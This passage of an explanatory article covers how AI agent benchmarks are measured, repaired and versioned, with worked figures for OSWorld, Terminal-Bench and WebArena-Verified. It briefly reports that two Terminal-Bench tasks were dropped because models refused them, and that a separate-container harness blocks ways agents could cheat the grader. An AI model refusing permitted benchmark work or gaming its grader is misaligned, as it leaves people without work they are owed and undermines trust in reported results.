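| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The last column follows from the formula for independent tasks. A task gets mixed results in three runs with probability 1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*), so the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is a third of the gap between "any" and "all". GPT-5.4-mini had the steadiest total scores of the three models but the least steady results on individual tasks.

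Comparing the last two columns also tests for shared disturbances. If outages or slow servers affected many tasks at once, the total scores would vary more than the individual tasks predict. They don't consistently do so here, but three runs are too few to rule out shared disturbances, and the team had already rerun the tasks it knew had been disrupted.

### Finding the cause of a changed score

To explain the three-point fall, the evaluator should first rerun the January agent in June as a control, with the same scaffold, prompts and settings. Ideally, the evaluator hosts the agent's model, so that its version can't change unnoticed. Suppose the January agent now solves 286 tasks (57.2%), down from 300 in January, and its successor solves 285. The two agents' scores are nearly the same, so there is no longer any reason to think the successor is worse.

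The old agent's drop of 2.8 points is twice the standard deviation of a difference, which suggests that something else has changed. Replaying the benchmark's reference solutions, which are stored actions or finished files that should always pass, can help find the change without running a model. If 12 of them now fail because a registry has withdrawn a package, the environment has changed. When a benchmark has no reference solutions, recorded actions from an agent's successful rollouts can be replayed instead, provided they don't depend on details such as the position of a button.

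The evaluator can then compare the old agent's two runs task by task. Say it lost 34 tasks it had solved in January and gained 20 it had failed. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. If the 12 broken tasks are all among the losses, the remaining 22 losses and 20 gains look like randomness, and repairing those 12 tasks should restore the score.

Results won't always be this tidy, but the combination of clues narrows the search.

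| Old agent | Reference solutions | New failures | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | All pass | Only the new agent has them | The new agent, or chance |
| Lower score | Some fail | The same tasks in every run | Environment or grader |
| Lower score | All pass | Crashes and timeouts | Machines, or a slow model service |
| Lower score | All pass | Scattered, with no crashes | Model version, scaffold or chance |

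The third row matters because a shortage of resources can stop an agent without affecting the reference solutions, which usually need less memory. Rerunning the control with more memory and time would test this explanation.

For a new comparison, the evaluator should alternate the two agents instead of running one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, so that an outage is more likely to affect both. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran a larger model a day after a smaller one and found an advantage of 0.0091, which might have come from a change at the provider. They checked that scores had not drifted during the larger model's runs. A few earlier runs, in which the two models had overlapped in time, showed a similar advantage of 0.0075. Alternating works less well if a disturbance affects the agents differently, as when a slow service hurts the agent that takes more steps.

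An evaluator who hosts the model can also switch off its randomness. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives the same output whatever the batch size but runs about 34% slower on average. With a fixed seed and a restored environment, two rollouts should then match token for token. If they don't, the evaluator can start looking for the cause at the first environment reply that differs. This is useful for diagnosis, but the resulting score is still only one of many the agent could have received.

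### Consistency and its price

Repeated runs also measure consistency, which an average success rate leaves out. The metric pass^k is the probability that an agent solves a task in all of *k* attempts, averaged over tasks. Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 60%. One always solves the same 60% of tasks, so its pass^3 is also 60%. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass^3 is 0.6³, or about 22%. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds unsupervised would much prefer the first.

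If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. For a task solved in 7 of 10 runs, the estimate for three attempts is 35/120, or 29%. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 with the other scaffold had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. A low pass^k isn't always the agent's fault, because an unstable environment also lowers it. For pass^5, one outage in five runs is enough to fail a task.

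At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, two runs of 500 tasks each cost $1,840 and give a first estimate of the standard deviation. Five runs, the minimum for pass^5, cost $4,600. Comparing two agents costs about $16,600 with 9 runs each (9,000 rollouts) and about $66,000 with 36 runs each.

Repeating only the unstable tasks would be cheaper. If the 50 changed verdicts all came from 100 tasks with an even chance of success, an extra pass over those tasks would cost $184 instead of $920. But unstable tasks are hard to identify. If the agent solves a task nine times in ten, it will pass both of the first two runs 81% of the time, and the task will look stable. The evaluator also has to average all the attempts at each repeated task, because rerunning only the failures and keeping any new successes would raise every agent's score, especially an erratic agent's.

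## Changing a benchmark without losing comparability

Once designers know that a task is broken, they can leave it in, which lowers every score, or repair it, which makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose faults make 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks impossible, and an agent solves 180 of the rest. It scores 49.9% (180/361). If the designers delete the 36 tasks, the same results give 55.4% (180/325). If they repair the tasks instead and the agent solves 20 of them, it also scores 55.4% (200/361).

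If every agent fails *b* of a benchmark's *N* tasks, deleting those tasks multiplies every score by *N*/(*N* − *b*), which here is 1.11. An agent at 40% gains 4.4 points and one at 80% gains 8.9. The ranking stays the same, but anyone who compares the new scores with last year's will overestimate how much agents have improved.

### OSWorld: repairs under the same name

XLANG Lab released OSWorld in April 2024 after four rounds of checks that took more than 400 hours. Over the next 15 months, the lab still received about 300 problem reports. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, which the lab released that July.

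The repairs changed the tasks, the graders and the machines. When the ticket site SeatGeek blocked agents, the team replaced it with Ticketek, a similar site. It also extended booking periods from four months to at least eight so dates would still be available. Some document graders changed from pass/fail to partial credit, which can raise the average score even if agents produce the same files.

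XLANG Lab kept a public log of its fixes. The lab says it mostly changed graders, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones, and reworded tasks only when necessary. Epoch AI describes a larger revision that updated most of the instructions as well as the graders.

XLANG Lab called OSWorld-Verified an "in-place upgrade" because the new tasks replaced the old ones at the same address. It reran leading agents, listed their results in a separate part of the leaderboard, and asked users to compare new results only with those. But not everyone adopted the new name, and Epoch AI found that even recent work still called the benchmark OSWorld. By the time Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark, the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the instructions without renaming it again. Epoch AI considers this very unusual for a benchmark that doesn't present itself as live, and warns that correcting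 errors in the tasks can give a "spurious appearance" that models have improved.

A score labeled "OSWorld" could therefore come from the 2024 tasks, the July 2025 tasks or a later edit. Reporting the commit ID, which identifies a saved version of the repository, would show which tasks were used. The best score rose from about 12% at release to 61% in July 2025, a rise so large that most of it must reflect better agents. A three-point gain between two papers is much harder to interpret, because changes to the tasks could explain it.

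Outside groups had also been making their own versions. According to XLANG Lab, people who found a fault had little reason to report it, so they fixed their own copies, and some changed tasks to get higher scores. XLANG did give the much longer tasks of June 2026 a new name, OSWorld 2.0, and kept the original benchmark's page online. This makes clear that the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but the revision of OSWorld 2.0 that August created the same problem on a smaller scale.

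### How far repairs can move a score

Buchanan and colleagues measured the effect of repairs directly by running 19 agents on both Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. The repairs changed 28 of the 89 tasks. In 16 of these, the instruction and the tests disagreed. Outside changes had affected 12 tasks, and 8 had problems with their environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

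Individual scores changed by up to 12 points, and agents moved by up to three places. The order was otherwise stable, with a rank correlation of 0.958. These five tasks show how much the effect varied:

| Task | What the repair changed | Pass rate on 2.0 | Pass rate on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instruction and memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
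| query-optimize | Instruction and time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The repairs raised the score on the full benchmark by about 4.2 points, averaged over all the agents. Five tasks, including the first three in the table, contributed 3.4 of those points. Agents had often solved these tasks correctly, but the old tests rejected their work. The faults also wasted money. In an earlier summary, Buchanan and colleagues report that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts at the changed tasks were spent on tasks that proved solvable in version 2.1.

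Some pass rates fell because the old version had been too lenient. On overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad solutions. The two weakest agents scored lower on 2.1 than on 2.0. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped these agents little.

Two teams can also repair the same fault differently. Z.ai had already repaired both instructions and environments in its own version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. When an instruction and a test disagreed, it rewrote the instruction to state what the test checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling agents what the test checks can give away part of the answer. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling agents that they couldn't view images, which disadvantages agents that can view them. A score on "the repaired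 Terminal-Bench" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given.

### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Terminal-Bench has long used version numbers of the form *x.y.z*. Under the scheme in Terminal-Bench's *Versioning*, *x.y* identified a branch of the code and *z* identified a commit on that branch. Users could tell which tasks an agent had attempted, but not whether an old score was still valid. Version 2.1, for instance, changed some instructions and environments but raised only the middle number.

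Since version 4.0, released in August 2026, each number has also indicated what to do with old results. Terminal-Bench defines the numbers as follows:

| Number that rises | What changed | Old results | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | Tasks or the agent's environment | Rerun the agent | A task gets more memory |
| *y*, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Grader | Regrade the saved work | An overly strict test accepts another correct answer |
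| *z*, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, moving dependencies or an unreliable reference solution | Reuse the scores | Maintainers fix a package at one version |

In the invented spreadsheet task, if the maintainers add "use commas as separators" to the instruction, agents may act differently, so they have to be run again. If the maintainers change the grader to accept semicolons, the agents' actions would have been the same, so the new grader can check the copies of march.csv from the earlier runs. Correcting a spelling mistake in the task's documentation affects neither the agents' actions nor the grading.

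Regrading requires the harness to have saved the agent's work. Terminal-Bench has done this since version 3.0 by running the agent and the grader in separate containers. When the agent finishes, the harness downloads its files, logs them and copies them to the grader's container. This setup also blocks several ways of cheating. Regrading is still impossible if the new grader needs something the harness never saved, such as a server that was running when the agent stopped.

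*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Australian clinical policy, shows how little work regrading can take. After finding an outdated answer about acute rheumatic fever, its designers rescored stored replies without rerunning any of the 28 models. They numbered the new release 1.4.1, whereas Terminal-Bench would have raised the middle number. Readers can interpret a version number only if the designers also publish their numbering rule.

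Version 4.0 required a rerun because the team had recalibrated the tasks' resources and changed the set of tasks. Terminal-Bench removed eight of the 74 tasks and added none:

- two because they were saturated
- two because models refused them
- two because solutions were public
- two because of unresolved problems with quality or platform compatibility

It also fixed 19 of the remaining tasks. (Snorkel AI's page counts 20.)

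The team calls a task saturated when every model class in every family of the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. If ten models each solve a task 98% of the time, the chance that they all pass all five attempts is only 36% (0.98⁵⁰). The rule will therefore keep some tasks that no longer separate the models, but it is unlikely to discard one that still does.

Removing tasks can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on why they were removed. Suppose an agent passes 25 of the 74 tasks, or 33.8%. Removing two that it always passes lowers its score to 31.9% (23/72), while removing two that it refuses raises it to 34.7% (25/72).

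The table compares scores from the Terminal-Bench 3.0 announcement with those on Snorkel AI's page for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each model used the same scaffold both times, though the effort settings may have differed.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
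| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

Snorkel AI gives margins of about three or four points for run-to-run variation in the 4.0 scores, so chance could explain every change except Fable 5's. Fable 5 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0 and leads it by seven points on 4.0. Someone who compared Fable 5's new score with GPT-5.6 Sol's old one would calculate a lead of ten points.

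Rerunning agents is expensive, and the 22 leaderboard entries with a listed price cost about $80,000 in total. Versioning each task separately can reduce this cost, because evaluators rerun only the tasks that are new or significantly different. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench changed the time limit for the whole set, so few earlier results could be reused. Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, advises developers to cite the full version tag and compare scores only within the corresponding leaderboard. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, does this. It tests all 66 tasks of version 4.0.0 and doesn't use an earlier method's version 2.0 scores as a baseline.

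The riskiest category of change is the one where maintainers keep the old scores. Pinning a package to one version keeps scores comparable only if that version behaves like the one earlier agents used. Changing a reference solution can also affect scores more than expected. Buchanan and colleagues report that the repair to overfull-hbox changed only the reference solution, but the pass rate fell by 17 points because the old grader had lacked a correct answer. Maintainers can guard against this by regrading a sample of old work before they decide to keep the scores.

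Version 4.0.0 was still the latest release in early December 2026, though the team has published milestones for later ones.

### WebArena-Verified

*WebArena Verified* describes ServiceNow's audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. The team kept the self-hosted websites and mainly clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected graders that didn't match their task.

Many of the old graders searched an agent's reply for a piece of text. A grader looking for "5" could accept "15", and one looking for "$1,200.00" could reject "1200". The new graders convert equivalent formats to a common form, based on the type of answer, before comparing them. If a task changes something on a website, the grader checks the site's stored data. ServiceNow has also stopped using language models as judges. Its graders can work from a recording of the agent's network traffic, so evaluators can regrade a run without starting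 the websites.

These changes reduced false negatives (correct work graded as a failure) by about 11% on the one baseline agent the team tested. The effect on the total score depends on how many false negatives there were. If the old graders had wrongly failed 100 of the 812 tasks, an 11% reduction would add 11 passes, or about 1.4 percentage points.

Agents now also have to reply in a fixed JSON format with a status code. Existing agents need only small changes, but old free-text answers may not fit the format, so Terminal-Bench's rule would require a rerun. WebArena's tasks are variants of 241 templates, and reports now average the results within each template before averaging across templates. An agent that passes all nine tasks from one template and fails the only task from another scores 90% by the old method and 50% by the new one, even though the verdict on each task is the same.

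Even with a verified benchmark, different groups may run different sets of tasks. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a text interface to the web, covers 789 of the 812 tasks because its evaluators couldn't download the Wikipedia files that the other 23 need. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that can call a site's programming interface instead of using a browser, but some of the new graders expect browser traffic. Its evaluators built a common set of graders and left out the tasks that span several sites, leaving 581 tasks.

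The benchmark's smaller "Hard" version has changed size but kept its name. It has 137 tasks in the abstract of *WebArena Verified* and 258 in ServiceNow's documentation.

### What a release has to contain

Other groups need different materials to rerun a benchmark, regrade it or adapt it.

| Item | Failure it prevents | What designers may be unable to release |
|---|---|---|
| Environment images, with the files that build them | Others start from a different state, or can't change it | A vendor's platform or copied web pages |
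| Pinned dependencies, with stored copies | An update or a missing download breaks a task | Online services and licensed software |
| Seeds | Generated tasks or random faults differ between runs | Control over a hosted model's randomness |
| Reference solutions | Nobody can tell a broken task from a hard one | Solutions to private tasks |
| Grader code | Grading errors stay hidden, and nobody can regrade | A hosted judging model |
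| Resource settings | Crashes and timeouts look like a lack of ability | The speed of a hosted model |
| Full logs and the agent's final files | Every change to the grader requires new runs | Logs that reveal private tasks |
| Model and scaffold versions, settings and dates | Different systems share one name | A proprietary model's weights |

An image is enough to rerun a benchmark, but someone who wants to translate the shop into German also needs the source files and permission to change them. Permission can be uncertain even when the code is open. The CUBE registry entry for AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified* lists an open-source license, but also carries a notice that the benchmark contains clones of live websites. When designers can't share a program, they can publish instructions for installing it. XLANG offers 43 extra OSWorld tasks for Windows, but for copyright reasons evaluators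 have to activate Windows before using them.

Files also need a host that can handle the demand. XLANG Lab originally kept OSWorld's starting files and correct answers on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people requested them. The lab has since moved the files to Hugging Face. Large images also discourage use. In February 2026, ServiceNow released WebArena images up to 92% smaller than the originals, according to its *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*.

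Designers should test the reference solutions under the conditions evaluators will use. A reviewer for Terminal-Bench, writing for Snorkel AI, ran the solutions and graders in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run would not have revealed.

A model's name and date aren't always enough to reproduce a result. Zhu and colleagues, who argue for a unified evaluation framework, point out that Microsoft's Azure service may block a prompt that OpenAI's own service accepts for the same model. Open models can also behave differently depending on the software that runs them. A release should therefore also record the provider, that software and its settings.

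The parts of a benchmark don't all have to change version together. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a machine-learning benchmark for protecting power grids, gives its parts separate version numbers. Version 1.1.0 changed some of the data, but results on the unchanged data keep the label 1.0.0.

If a provider withdraws a proprietary model, nobody can rerun it, though other groups can still regrade its saved work.
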